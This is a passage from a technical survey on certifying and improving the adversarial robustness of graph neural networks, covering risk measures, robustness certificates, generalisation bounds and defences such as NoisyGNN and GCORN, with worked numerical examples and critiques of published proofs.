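Average risk is the right measure when nobody is choosing the changes to cause harm. Sensor noise, typing errors and missing records all alter graphs, and a developer may want to know how often they will disturb the predictions. Worst-case risk is too pessimistic here because it could depend entirely on an error that almost never occurs. Abbahaddou and colleagues object that most tests of defences ignore how likely each attack is, and they recommend their estimate as a "security checkpoint" alongside the usual attacks. The estimate can reveal a model that fails even without an attacker, but it can't replace those attacks.

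However, the average depends on how probable each change is, and giving every change the same probability makes added links dominate. Of Cora's possible edge flips, 99.85% add a link and 0.15% delete one. If the attacker may make up to five flips, fewer than two in a million of the possible changes use fewer than five. A uniform average on Cora therefore mainly measures the effect of adding five links between mostly unrelated papers. If the real errors are missing citations, the developer should sample deletions instead.

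Some researchers have proposed measures between the two extremes. In *Robustness Between the Worst and Average Case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) raise the harm from each change to a power $q$, take the mean, and then take the $q$-th root:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\text{harm}^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

This measure equals the average when $q = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $q$ grows. In the example where one change in 100 causes a harm of 1, it is 0.01 for $q = 1$, 0.1 for $q = 2$, 0.63 for $q = 10$ and 0.95 for $q = 100$. A larger $q$ gives more weight to rare, harmful changes, which makes the measure harder to estimate from uniform samples. Rice and colleagues instead use a Markov chain method that draws more of its samples from harmful changes.

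*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) instead requires a model to withstand most but not all changes. The user sets a share $\rho$ of changes to ignore, and the risk is the largest harm among the rest. In the same example, the risk is 0 if $\rho$ is 1% and 1 if $\rho$ is 0.5%. The measure is easy to interpret for random errors, but an attacker may look for the changes it ignores.

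The layer-by-layer bound $B$ also covers these measures, because it limits the harm from every change and none of the measures can exceed the maximum harm. It is looser for smaller $q$. In the example with 100 changes, $B$ must be at least 1, which makes it at least ten times too high for $q = 2$ and at least 1.6 times too high for $q = 10$.

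## Bounding the share of predictions an attacker can change

A limit on how far a GNN's scores can move is hard to interpret on its own. The share of predictions that an attacker can change is easier to judge, and certificates limit it directly. If the output distance is the share of nodes whose predicted class changes, then on any given graph

$$\text{share changed by known attacks} \;\leq\; \text{worst-case risk} \;\leq\; \text{share without a certificate}.$$

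The left side is the lower bound that any attack experiment gives. The right side holds because only predictions without a certificate can change.

The lower and upper bounds must be for the same attacker. Suppose a method certifies 620 of the predictions on a 1,000-node graph against up to five edge changes. Separate attacks, each with its own five changes, succeed on 210 of the other 380 nodes, which leaves 170 undecided. If every node faces its own attacker, the risk is between 21% and 38%.

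Now suppose one attacker can make only five changes in total across the whole graph. The upper limit of 38% still holds, but the lower limit of 21% does not, because the 210 successes may come from 210 different changed graphs. A valid lower limit has to come from a single changed graph. If the most harmful one found so far changes 20 predictions, the risk is between 2% and 38%.

### Replacing the network with an easier problem

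*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) gave the first certificates for GNNs. They cover feature attacks on GCNs with binary features, such as the word indicators in Cora. The attacker may flip at most $Q$ features in total and at most $q$ at any one node.

To certify a node, one must show that its margin over every rival class stays positive for all allowed flips. The lowest possible margin is hard to compute, so the method solves an easier problem whose minimum is never higher. If the easier minimum is positive, the true one is too. This takes four steps:

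1. Keep only the part of the graph that can affect the target node.
2. Find a range for the input to each ReLU. In the first layer, rank the possible flips by their effect and add up the largest ones the budget allows. In later layers, combine the ranges from the layer before.
3. If a ReLU's range does not cross zero, keep the ReLU as it is. If it does, replace the ReLU with a triangle of possible outputs.
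4. Minimise the margin over everything that the triangles and the budget allow.

For an input $x$ between $R < 0$ and $S > 0$, the triangle contains every output $h$ with

$$h \geq 0, \qquad h \geq x, \qquad h \leq \frac{S\,(x-R)}{S-R}.$$

For example, if the range is −2 to 4, the triangle permits outputs up to 1.33 at $x=0$, where the true output is 0. Suppose the margin is $1 + h_1 - h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both the ReLU of the same input $x$, so the true margin is always 1. The easier problem allows $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1.33$ at $x=0$, so its minimum is −0.33 and the node gets no certificate. If the range were −1 to 1, the minimum would be 0.5 and the node would get one. The number of certificates therefore depends heavily on the ranges from the second step.

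The easier problem is a linear program, and Zügner and Günnemann proved that letting features take fractional values between 0 and 1 does not lower its minimum. Solving one program for every node and rival class would be slow, so they use the dual, a related maximisation problem in which every allowed solution gives a lower bound on the margin. A default solution needs no optimisation and takes about as much computation as running the reduced network once per class.

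The dual also gives each possible flip a score for how much it could lower the margin. The bound subtracts the $Q$ highest scores, taking at most $q$ from any one node. One can then make those flips and run the real network. If the prediction changes, the node is provably open to attack. If it doesn't and the bound is negative, the node remains undecided.

Zügner and Günnemann tested the method on three citation graphs with $q$ set to 1% of the features, or about 29 words per paper on Cora-ML, a version of Cora with 2,995 papers. After ordinary training, they could certify only a few of the nodes, and many were provably vulnerable even to small budgets. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2020) report in *Abstract Interpretation Based Robustness Certification for Graph Convolutional Networks* that the method leaves few nodes undecided. The low certified share was therefore mostly due to the networks'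 lack of robustness rather than a loose bound.

Liu, Peng and colleagues replaced the linear program with intervals. In one of their examples, a hidden unit has the value 0.1, and the attacker's one flip can add at most 0.2 or subtract at most 0.6, so the unit's range is −0.5 to 0.3. The method passes such ranges forward through the network for all nodes at once, and ran faster than the 2019 method in their tests. However, intervals discard the relationship between units. In the example above with $x$ between −2 and 4, both $h_1$ and $h_2$ can be anything from 0 to 4, so the lowest margin is −3 instead of −0.33.

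Reachability analysis computes a set guaranteed to contain every output the attacker can cause, and its simplest form uses intervals. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) uses polyhedra, which can keep linear relationships between units that intervals lose. The calculation is also differentiable, so it can guide training.

### Exact certificates for PageRank models

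Structural attacks need a different approach because they change how much nodes influence each other. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) provides one for a family of models based on PageRank, a measure of node importance.

In these models, a small network first gives each node a score for every class from that node's features alone. The final scores of node $v$ are a weighted average over all nodes. The weight of node $u$ is the share of time that a random walker spends there if, at each step, the walker follows a random outgoing edge with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps back to $v$. Write $\pi_v(u)$ for this share and $g_u$ for the lead of the predicted class over a rival in node $u$'s own scores. The margin of $v$ is then

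$$m_v = \sum_u \pi_v(u)\, g_u.$$

An edge change affects only the $\pi_v(u)$, so the attacker's task is to steer the walker towards nodes that favour the rival class.

Suppose $v$ has edges to $a$ and $b$, each of which has an edge only to itself, and the leads are 1 for $v$, 2 for $a$ and −1 for $b$. With $\alpha = 0.85$, the walker spends 15% of the time at $v$ and 42.5% at each of the others, so the margin is $0.15 + 0.85 - 0.425 = 0.575$. If the attacker deletes the edge to $a$, the walker spends 85% of the time at $b$ and the margin falls to −0.70. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the same deletion only reduces the margin from 0.8 to 0.2, so the prediction does not change. In the 2019 experiments, lowering $\alpha$ also increased the certified share significantly and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%.

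If each node has its own limit on edge changes, an algorithm can find the most harmful graph exactly and in polynomial time. It calculates how much the walker favours the rival class after leaving each node, makes the edge changes at each node that most help the attacker within that node's limit, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This works because each node's changes leave the other nodes' limits unaffected. Since the result is exact, every node either has a certificate or is provably open to attack.

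The most harmful graph for a given pair of classes is the same whichever node the walker starts from, so with seven classes, $7 \times 7 = 49$ runs are enough for all the nodes. Even with 10,000 edges that the attacker could change, the algorithm needed only a few iterations and a few seconds.

But per-node limits can allow a very powerful attacker. A limit of one change per node permits 2,995 changes at once on Cora-ML. In the experiments, the limit for a node with $d$ edges was also tied to $d$, at $\max(d - 11 + s, 0)$, where $s$ is the attack strength. At $s=5$, the limit is zero for nodes with six or fewer edges, and the average node in Cora-ML has only 2.8. The attacker also had to leave a spanning tree intact, about a third of the edges. Certified shares from these experiments are therefore hard to compare with those from other work.

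Limiting the total number of changes makes the problem NP-hard. The attacker must now choose where to make the changes, and Bojchevski and Günnemann showed that this includes the problem of choosing the $k$ links that raise a page's PageRank the most. That problem is W[1]-hard, so researchers do not expect any algorithm to solve it in time polynomial in the size of the graph with an exponent that does not depend on $k$. It also has no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme.

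The relaxation used for this case undercounts the attacker's changes. Each edge change at a node uses only a fraction of a unit of budget, equal to the node's PageRank divided by the highest PageRank it could reach under attack. If a node is at half its maximum, two changes there count as one. The relaxed attacker is therefore stronger than the real one, so a positive margin still certifies robustness, but a negative margin may result only from the undercounting.

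### Voting over random copies of the graph

Randomised smoothing works with almost any network because it only requires running the network. It makes many randomly changed copies of the graph, classifies each copy and takes the majority vote. A certificate then applies to the vote, not to the original network.

The guarantee comes from comparing the copies before and after an attack. Suppose the random changes flip each pair of nodes with probability 0.2, and the attacker flips one pair. That pair is in its original state in 80% of the copies before the attack and in 20% after it. If a class gets 90% of the votes before the attack, the worst case is that it gets the votes of all the copies with the pair in its original state and half of the rest. Its share after the attack is $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 60\%$, so it still wins. A class that starts with 85% could fall to 40% and lose.

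Flipping the connection between each pair of nodes with probability 0.2 would add more than 700,000 edges to Cora, so practical schemes delete edges much more often than they add them. This weakens the guarantee against added edges. If the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.6 and adds each missing one with probability 0.001, a 90% vote can fall to 83% after the attacker deletes an edge, but to 54% after the attacker adds one.

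Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, use what they know about how information travels through the network. They consider an attacker who controls a few nodes and can give them any features at all. Each random copy deletes edges with probability $p_d$ and hides all the features of a node with probability $p_a$. The attacker can influence a copy only if some path from a controlled node to the target remains intact and the controlled node's features are visible. Let $\Delta$ be the highest chance of this over all choices of controlled nodes. No class can gain or lose more than $\Delta$ of the vote, so the prediction is safe if

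$$p_{\text{leader}} - \Delta > p_{\text{runner-up}} + \Delta.$$

Take $p_d = 0.6$ and $p_a = 0.8$. If the attacker controls the target node itself, the chance is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. For a neighbour with a single edge to the target and no other short path, it is $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$, and for a node two links away it is $0.4^2 \times 0.2 = 0.032$. For several nodes, Scholten and colleagues bound $\Delta$ by treating the chances as independent. If the leading class has 80% of the vote and the runner-up has 18%, the limits are as follows:

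| | Target only | Target and one neighbour | Target and two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on $\Delta$ | 20% | 26% | 32% |
| Lowest share for the leading class | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| Highest share for the runner-up | 38% | 44% | 50% |

The prediction is certified against an attacker who controls two nodes but not three.

Scholten and colleagues computed certificates for Cora-ML in 17 seconds. They report that an earlier smoothing method by Bojchevski and colleagues (2020) took up to 25 minutes and covered much weaker attackers. But their own method cannot certify a prediction once $\Delta$ reaches 0.5, however large the margin of victory. If it hides features without deleting edges, certifying against five controlled nodes requires hiding the features of more than 87% of the nodes, and certifying against ten requires more than 93%. The network may lose accuracy on such sparse copies.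 The method also assumes that the attacker does not add edges, because new edges could create any number of new paths.

The votes over all possible copies are too many to count, so smoothing estimates them from a sample, and each certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If that confidence is 95% for each of 1,000 nodes, up to 50 certificates could be false on average, which is five percentage points of the certified share. Being 95% sure that all of them are true requires 99.995% confidence for each. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 3.3 times as many samples for the same precision.

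### Certificates since 2025

For small networks that sum the features of neighbouring nodes, exact verifiers now outperform the older bounds against edge deletions, since they can determine the robustness of nearly every node in Cora. Recent certificates are more useful for larger networks and against attackers who can make several kinds of change.

*AGNNCert* (2025) offers deterministic certificates against changes to edges, nodes and features. It notes that almost all earlier certified defences cover only one kind of change and are each designed for a single task.

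A vote can be deterministic if it uses a fixed division of the graph instead of random copies. For example, suppose a fixed rule assigns every possible edge to one of 60 groups, and the network classifies the target once for each group, using only that group's edges. Each edge belongs to one group, so changing it can change only one vote. If the leading class has 41 votes and the runner-up 13, then 13 changes leave the leader ahead by at least 28 to 26, while 14 could produce a tie. The prediction is therefore certain to withstand 13 edge changes, with no sampling error. If the edges are directed and the rule puts all the edges leaving a node in the same group, an attacker who controls a node other than the target can also change only one vote.

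The drawback is that each vote uses very little of the graph. With 60 groups, a network would receive about 90 of Cora's 5,429 citation links at a time, and most papers would have no links. The vote would then depend mainly on the papers' own words. A high certified share may therefore mean that the model makes little use of the edges, so one should compare its accuracy with that of a network that ignores them.

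*Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks* (2026) treats node features as random, calculates how their uncertainty spreads through the network, and derives probabilistic certificates for feature changes of limited Euclidean length. It uses Taylor expansions to approximate how the uncertainty passes through the activation functions, so the resulting probabilities are strict guarantees only if one also bounds the error of those expansions.

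### One attacker and one changed graph

Most of these certificates apply to one node at a time. Counting the nodes without a certificate gives a valid upper bound, but it assumes the attacker can make the worst changes for every node at once. In reality, the model makes all its predictions on the same changed graph, and an attacker who uses some of the budget near one node has less left for the others.

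Schuchardt and colleagues addressed this problem in 2021 with collective certificates, which limit how many predictions can change together. The idea is to combine the results for individual nodes in one optimisation problem. Let $b_e$ be 1 if the attacker makes change $e$ and 0 otherwise, let $C_v$ be the set of changes that can affect node $v$, and let $k_v$ be the smallest number of such changes that its certificate does not rule out. The attacker's best result is then at most

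$$\max_b \;\#\Big\{v : \sum_{e \in C_v} b_e \geq k_v\Big\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_e b_e \leq Q.$$

Suppose the 380 uncertified nodes from the first example fall into 38 separate neighbourhoods of ten nodes each, and no single edge change can affect two neighbourhoods. With five changes, the attacker can affect at most five neighbourhoods, so at most 50 predictions can change. The upper limit on the risk falls from 38% to 5%, with no change to the network.

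Certificates for smaller budgets reduce the upper bound further. If every one of the 380 predictions provably withstands any single change, the attacker needs at least two changes per neighbourhood and can overcome only two neighbourhoods, or 20 nodes. The known attack changed 20 predictions, so the risk would be exactly 2%.

The optimisation problem has whole-number variables and can be slow to solve on a large graph. Allowing fractional values makes it a linear program. The attacker could then overcome two and a half neighbourhoods, which gives a limit of 25 nodes. This limit is slightly too high but is still a valid upper bound.

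Collective certificates help most when the network has few layers and the graph is sparse, because then a change affects few nodes. They help less with the PageRank models, where one change can affect every prediction. With per-node limits, one graph is the most harmful for every node in a given class that could switch to a given rival class. If there are only two classes, two such graphs together change every prediction that can change, so one of them changes at least half of those predictions. The uncertified share is then at most twice the true risk.

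*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* also derives the collective robustness of a whole graph from its polyhedra.

### From tested graphs to new ones

When a model will receive new graphs, the certified share among the tested ones is not by itself a bound on the expected risk.

The simplest remedy is to certify a random sample of graphs that were not used in training. With 95% confidence, the worst-case risk is then at most the share of sampled graphs without a certificate plus 0.089 for a sample of 188 graphs, or plus 0.039 for 1,000, by Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality does not apply to the training graphs in this way, because the network's weights were chosen to fit them.

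Generalisation bounds do apply to training data. They bound the robust error, the probability that the prediction is wrong on the original graph or on some graph within the budget. The share of predictions an attacker can change is never higher than the robust error, because if two graphs with the same correct label get different predictions, at least one of the predictions is wrong.

PAC-Bayesian bounds, a type of generalisation bound, rest on the idea that a good network should still perform well after small random changes to its weights. If it does, many nearby networks fit the training data equally well, and the good fit is less likely to be an accident of the exact weights. The bound depends on how far the distribution of these nearby networks is from a distribution fixed before training.

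Sun and Lin (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, derived bounds of this type for graph classification. For a GCN with $l$ layers and $m$ training graphs, the robust error is at most

$$\hat{R}_\gamma + \mathcal{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2\, l^2\, h\ln(lh)\,\Phi + \ln(ml/\delta)}{\gamma^2 m}}\right)$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $\hat{R}_\gamma$ is the share of training graphs on which an attack can reduce the margin of the correct class to $\gamma$ or less. $B$ is a limit on the spectral norm of the features, $h$ is the width of the widest layer, and $\Phi$ depends on the norms of the weights. The symbol $\mathcal{O}$ hides a constant factor. The theorem assumes that all the graphs are independent draws from the same distribution.

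The attacker in this theorem may change the features by up to $\epsilon$ and the edges without limit. Edge changes do not affect the second term, because the spectral norm of a normalised adjacency matrix never exceeds 1, but they do affect the first term, $\hat{R}_\gamma$. Computing $\hat{R}_\gamma$ exactly requires finding the worst attack on every training graph, so one still needs certificates to bound it.

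Sun and Lin define the attacked graphs as the output of an attack algorithm, which may depend on the network's weights. Their proof, however, compares two networks with slightly different weights, and an attacker of either network must be able to use the worst graph for the other. This is true if the attacker can choose from one fixed set of changes, but it can fail for the output of a single algorithm, so running a particular attack would not be enough for the proof.

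The second term can be calculated from the constants in the proof. One example is a two-layer GCN of width 16 with $B = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, trained on 188 graphs. If both weight matrices have spectral and Frobenius norms of 1, the most favourable case for these spectral norms, the term is about 59. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Getting the term below 1 would take more than 656,000 training graphs, and getting it below 0.1 would take about 66 million. The attack makes the term only 10% larger, through the factor $B + \epsilon$, so it is not the main reason the bound is vacuous.

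*PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the factor $h\ln(lh)$ with the number of classes $K$. A network with $K$ outputs responds to small weight changes in at most $K$ directions per weight matrix, so the analysis concentrates on those directions and allows more noise in the others. With two classes and everything else unchanged, the 59 in the example would fall to about 10, which is still vacuous.

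The proof of this improvement also has a gap. Its central lemma sets the change in the output equal to a first-order approximation, which is exact only if the output is linear in the weights. For example, in a network that multiplies its input by two weights of 1, raising both to 1.1 changes the output by 21%, but the approximation gives 20%. The bound is unproven without a limit on the approximation's error.

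Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalization Bounds of GCNs for Adversarially Robust Node Classification*, study a single graph in which only some nodes are labelled. They bound the robust error on the unlabelled nodes under feature attacks, assuming the labelled nodes are chosen at random. The first term of their bound is the share of labelled nodes whose margin is at most $\gamma$ plus the largest reduction in margin an attack could cause. This term is easy to compute because it uses a layer-by-layer norm bound instead of an actual attack.

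The remaining terms are again too large for the bound to be useful. On Cora with 140 labelled papers, the terms that do not depend on the network add about 0.56 to the bound at 95% confidence. Another term measures the complexity of the network. For two layers and seven classes, it is about 7.5 times the size of the features, even if $\gamma$ and the limits on the weights and on the graph matrix are all 1. Wen and colleagues note that the bound can grow exponentially with depth and become vacuous.

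*Adversarial Robust Generalization of Graph Neural Networks* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of GNNs for node classification. It uses covering numbers, which count the representative networks needed for every network in a class to behave almost like one of them. The analysis shows which architectural features widen the gap between training and test performance under attack, and experiments on standard datasets support this. Bounds like these can help a designer choose between architectures, even when the bounds are too high to certify one.

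*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) bounds adversarial risk from above and below using only the training data. The bounds require independent examples but assume almost nothing else about the distribution. They depend on the adversarial complexity, a number calculated from the training set. In this branch of statistics, complexity broadly reflects how many of the examples determine the solution. If only a few do, new examples are unlikely to contradict it. The user can also train against a few sample attacks and then calculate the risk for a much larger set of attacks.

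Their theory covers support vector regression and related optimisation problems, but not GNNs, whose training has no unique solution and usually stops at an approximate one. A possible workaround is to train a GNN on separate data, freeze it, and fit a support vector model to its outputs. The layer-by-layer bound would then limit how far an attacker could move each input to that model.

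## Training networks to have a lower bound

For a feature attack on a GCN, the upper bound is the budget times the node's walk sum times $\Pi$, the product of the weight norms. The attacker sets the budget and the graph determines the walk sum, but the weights come from training, so a designer can try to make $\Pi$ small. A designer can also add random noise to the network, or change how it combines the nodes into one prediction for a whole graph. Sofiane Ennadir and Johannes Lutzeyer, with various colleagues, have worked on all three approaches. Each lowers a bound, but this does not guarantee that the network is harder to attack, because a bound can fall while the true risk stays the same.

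### Adding random noise

Ennadir and colleagues proposed NoisyGNN, which adds Gaussian noise inside the network during both training and prediction. This makes the output random, so the risk measures how far an attack shifts the output's distribution.

Suppose the network's scores for a node are $\mu$ on the original graph and $\mu'$ on the attacked one, and every score then receives independent noise with mean 0 and variance $\beta$. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two resulting distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$ is the average of $\ln(p(z)/q(z))$ over outputs $z$ drawn from $p$. For Gaussians with the same variance,

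$$\ln\frac{p(z)}{q(z)} = \frac{\lVert z-\mu'\rVert^2 - \lVert z-\mu\rVert^2}{2\beta}.$$

Write $z = \mu + t$, where $t$ is the noise. The numerator becomes $\lVert\mu-\mu'\rVert^2 + 2\,t\cdot(\mu-\mu')$, and the second term averages to zero because the noise does. The divergence is therefore

$$D = \frac{\lVert\mu-\mu'\rVert^2}{2\beta}.$$

Any limit on the change in the output now also limits the divergence. For a two-layer GCN under a structural attack, the change is at most $2\,\Pi\,\lVert X\rVert\,\epsilon$, so $\gamma = 2(\Pi\lVert X\rVert\epsilon)^2/\beta$. For a feature attack, $\gamma = (\Pi\epsilon)^2/(2\beta)$, and in both cases doubling the variance halves $\gamma$.

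A divergence is hard to interpret, but Pinsker's inequality uses it to limit how much probabilities can change. If the divergence between two distributions is $D$, no event's probability can differ between them by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$. Suppose an attack moves the scores by 0.2 and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Then $D = 0.02$, and the probability of any outcome changes by at most 0.1. If the network predicted "fraud" on 65% of its runs before the attack, it still does so on at least 55% of them afterwards. The exact limit for two Gaussians this far apart is 0.08, slightly below Pinsker's bound.

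Where the noise can be added depends on the attack. For a feature attack, the designer can add it at any layer, because the later layers process both versions in the same way, which cannot make them easier to tell apart. In a structural attack, the later layers also use the altered graph. For example, deleting the edge between the second and third nodes of the three-node path gives the first two nodes identical rows in $\hat{A}$. A graph layer after the noise then gives these two nodes exactly equal outputs on every run. On the original graph, without an activation, their outputs are almost never equal, so the divergence is infinite however large $\beta$ is. The structural bound therefore requires adding the noise after the last layer that uses the graph. The published proof adds it there, although the paper's general description also allows noise between layers.

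Increasing $\beta$ also makes the network pick the top class less often. For example, if a node has two possible classes and the top one leads by 0.8, the network picks the top class on 71% of runs when the variance is 1. Raising the variance to 100 makes the bound a hundred times lower, but the network then picks the top class on only 52% of runs.

If the noise is independent and equally strong for every score, the most frequent class over many runs of the network is the one with the highest score before the noise. A vote over these runs therefore gives the same predictions as the network without noise, and the same attacks succeed. For fixed weights, lowering $\gamma$ by any amount protects none of the vote's predictions. Noise at the output can improve the vote only by changing the weights learned in training.

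### Results for NoisyGNN

Ennadir and colleagues tested the method on the citation graphs Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, and on PolBlogs, a graph of links between political blogs. The networks had two graph layers of width 16 followed by a small ordinary network, and each result is an average over ten runs. Three attacks changed 5% or 10% of the edges. Mettack chooses edges using gradients through the training process, PGD follows the gradient of the network's loss, and DICE deletes edges within classes and adds edges between classes.

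The rival defences were GNN-Jaccard, which removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features; GNN-SVD, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation; RobustGCN, which represents each node by a Gaussian distribution; and GNNGuard. With a GCN as the underlying model, the noisy version was the most accurate in 8 of the 16 tests with Mettack and PGD. It did well on Cora and CiteSeer but lost by a wide margin elsewhere:

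| Graph and attack | NoisyGCN | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, Mettack 5% | 81.2% | 78.9% (GNN-Jaccard) |
| Cora, Mettack 10% | 74.5% | 76.7% (GNN-Jaccard) |
| CiteSeer, PGD 5% | 64.5% | 62.9% (GNN-Jaccard) |
| PubMed, Mettack 10% | 73.3% | 84.1% (GNNGuard) |
| PolBlogs, Mettack 10% | 73.4% | 84.8% (GNN-SVD) |

NoisyGCN trains much faster than GNNGuard, taking 2.4 seconds on PubMed compared with 731. Noise also combines easily with other defences. When Mettack changed 25% of Cora's edges, adding noise raised the accuracy of a GCN with GNNGuard from 69.5% to 72.4%. Adding noise sometimes reduced accuracy slightly, as when a GIN with GNNGuard fell from 67.0% to 66.2% against PGD on CiteSeer.

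The main comparison leaves out an undefended network, so it is hard to tell how much the noise contributes. This matters most for feature attacks, which the paper tests on OGBN-Arxiv, a larger citation graph. NoisyGCN scored 65.8% against random noise and 64.9% against PGD, ahead of three other defences. Abbahaddou and colleagues report 68.2% and 67.5% for a plain GCN in what seems to be the same set-up. Two of the rival defences have identical scores in both papers, so the results are probably comparable. If so, the plain GCN beat every defence in the noise paper's feature tests, and it was more accurate under random noise than NoisyGCN was without any attack (66.9%).

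### Making the weights orthonormal

A matrix $W$ has orthonormal columns if $W^\top W = I$. Its singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, are all 1, so its spectral norm is also 1. If every layer has such weights, $\Pi = 1$ and a node's output can change by at most $\epsilon$ times the node's walk sum. Abbahaddou and colleagues built this constraint into a GCN variant called GCORN (Graph Convolutional Orthonormal Robust Network).

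Training does not produce orthonormal weights by itself, so GCORN replaces each weight matrix with a nearby orthonormal one every time it runs. It starts with $W_0 = W$ and repeats

$$W_{k+1} = W_k\left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}Q_k\right), \qquad Q_k = I - W_k^\top W_k.$$

The matrix $Q_k$ measures how far $W_k$ is from orthonormal. The correction comes from the Taylor series of $(I-Q_k)^{-1/2}$. Higher-order versions keep more terms of the series, the next being $\tfrac{3}{8}Q_k^2$.

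Each round changes every singular value $s$ to $s(3-s^2)/2$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999, while a value of 1 stays at 1. But a value of 3 becomes −9, and the process diverges. GCORN prevents this by first dividing the matrix by its spectral norm, which keeps every singular value at or below 1 from then on. The bound therefore holds even if the process stops after a few rounds. A singular value of exactly 0 never changes, so the process cannot correct a matrix that maps some direction to zero.

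Every step is differentiable, so training adjusts the original weights while taking the projection into account. The projection's running time depends on the width of the layers but not on the number of nodes or edges. With the first-order version, training on Cora took 4.8 seconds, compared with 2.8 for a plain GCN. The third-order version took 10.9 seconds and raised accuracy under random feature noise from 77.1% to 78.6%.

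Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm would alone give $\Pi \leq 1$. The projection also raises the smaller singular values to 1, so that less of the signal fades from layer to layer. This leaves the bound unchanged but can make the network more sensitive in directions it previously almost ignored, so it tends to bring the risk closer to the bound rather than reduce it.

Orthonormal weights also do not control the norms in the theorem that motivated them. The feature theorem of Abbahaddou and colleagues uses the largest row or column sum of absolute values, and a $16 \times 16$ orthonormal matrix with entries of $\pm\tfrac14$ has row sums of 4. The guarantee for GCORN comes from the version of the theorem with spectral norms, and it covers only the graph layers. The networks in the experiments end with a small ordinary network, which can enlarge a change again unless its weights are limited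 too.

### Results for GCORN

Against feature attacks, GCORN had the highest accuracy in 18 of 20 tests on five graphs. Under the PGD attack on Cora, its accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 54.1% for a plain GCN and 68.6% for Parseval regularisation, an older method that penalises weights that are not orthonormal. Most of GCORN's improvement over the plain GCN therefore doesn't depend on its particular projection, which supports the idea that controlling the weights helps. On OGBN-Arxiv, GCORN improved on a plain GCN by only 0.6 points.

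The two losses were on PubMed and OGBN-Arxiv against Nettack, which attacks individual nodes. Each of these tests used 40 target nodes, so one node counts for 2.5 points. The losses of 0.9 points therefore mean little, as does GCORN's lead of 0.8 points on Cora.

Some of the feature attacks are large. The random attack adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 or 1 to every feature. On Cora, which has 1,433 features, a standard deviation of 0.5 moves each node's feature vector by a distance of about 19. If the vectors are normalised to length 1, the change is about 19 times as long as the original vector. A good score against this attack is useful to know about, but the bound for such a large budget is too high to explain it.

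For structural attacks, Abbahaddou and colleagues allowed changes to 10% of the edges and compared six defences and a plain GCN. GCORN was the most accurate in 8 of 12 tests. It lost all three on PubMed and one on Cora:

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mettack | 77.3% (first) | 73.7% (first) | 71.8% (GNNGuard 84.8%) | 79.2% (first) |
| PGD | 79.9% (first) | 73.1% (first) | 77.4% (GNNGuard 84.3%) | 84.1% (first) |
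| DICE | 78.9% (Parseval 79.7%) | 74.6% (first) | 78.1% (RobustGCN 79.8%) | 81.1% (first) |

In the DICE test on PubMed, GCORN scored lower than the undefended GCN's 79.4%. NoisyGNN showed a similar pattern, as it also scored more than ten points below GNNGuard when Mettack changed 10% of PubMed's edges. GNNGuard removes suspicious edges, which neither noise nor orthonormal weights can do.

GCORN also improved graph classification accuracy under the PGD attack, from 56.7% to 65.4% on the protein dataset PROTEINS and from 54.9% to 62.4% on NCI1, a set of molecules. Without an attack, accuracy on NCI1 fell from 75.7% to 74.8%.

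### Starting weights and the number of epochs

The final weights depend on the random initial weights and on how long training lasts. In their paper on initialisation, Ennadir and colleagues bound the norms of the final weights in terms of both, assuming plain gradient descent.

In each epoch, gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate $\eta$ from the weights. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the change in the weights, and let $W_*$ be the optimum that training approaches, where the gradient is zero. At $W_{t-1}$ the gradient is then at most $L\lVert W_{t-1} - W_*\rVert$, which gives

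$$\lVert W_t\rVert \leq (1+\eta L)\lVert W_{t-1}\rVert + \eta L\lVert W_*\rVert.$$

The theorem assumes $\eta L \leq 1$ and replaces $1+\eta L$ with 2. After $t$ epochs, the printed limit on each layer's norm is

$$2^t\lVert W_0\rVert + 2^{t+1}\lVert W_*\rVert.$$

The experiments used 300 epochs, and $2^{300}$ is about $2\times 10^{90}$. The bound multiplies the layers' limits, so for two layers the factor is about $10^{180}$. Output distances in practice are too small for such a bound to be informative.

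Ennadir and colleagues point out that one can use $(1+\eta L)^t$ instead of $2^t$, and that this is roughly $1 + t\eta L$ for a small learning rate. Their printed proof sharpens only the term with $W_0$, but solving the inequality above exactly improves both terms:

$$\lVert W_t\rVert \leq (1+\eta L)^t\big(\lVert W_0\rVert + \lVert W_*\rVert\big) - \lVert W_*\rVert.$$

How much this helps depends on $L$, which is usually unknown. The linear approximation is accurate only if $t\eta L$ is small, not just $\eta L$. With their learning rate of 0.01 and 300 epochs, the factors are:

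| $L$ | $(1+\eta L)^{300}$ | $1 + 300\,\eta L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 19.8 | 4 |
| 10 | $2.6\times10^{12}$ | 31 |
| 100 | $2\times10^{90}$ | 301 |

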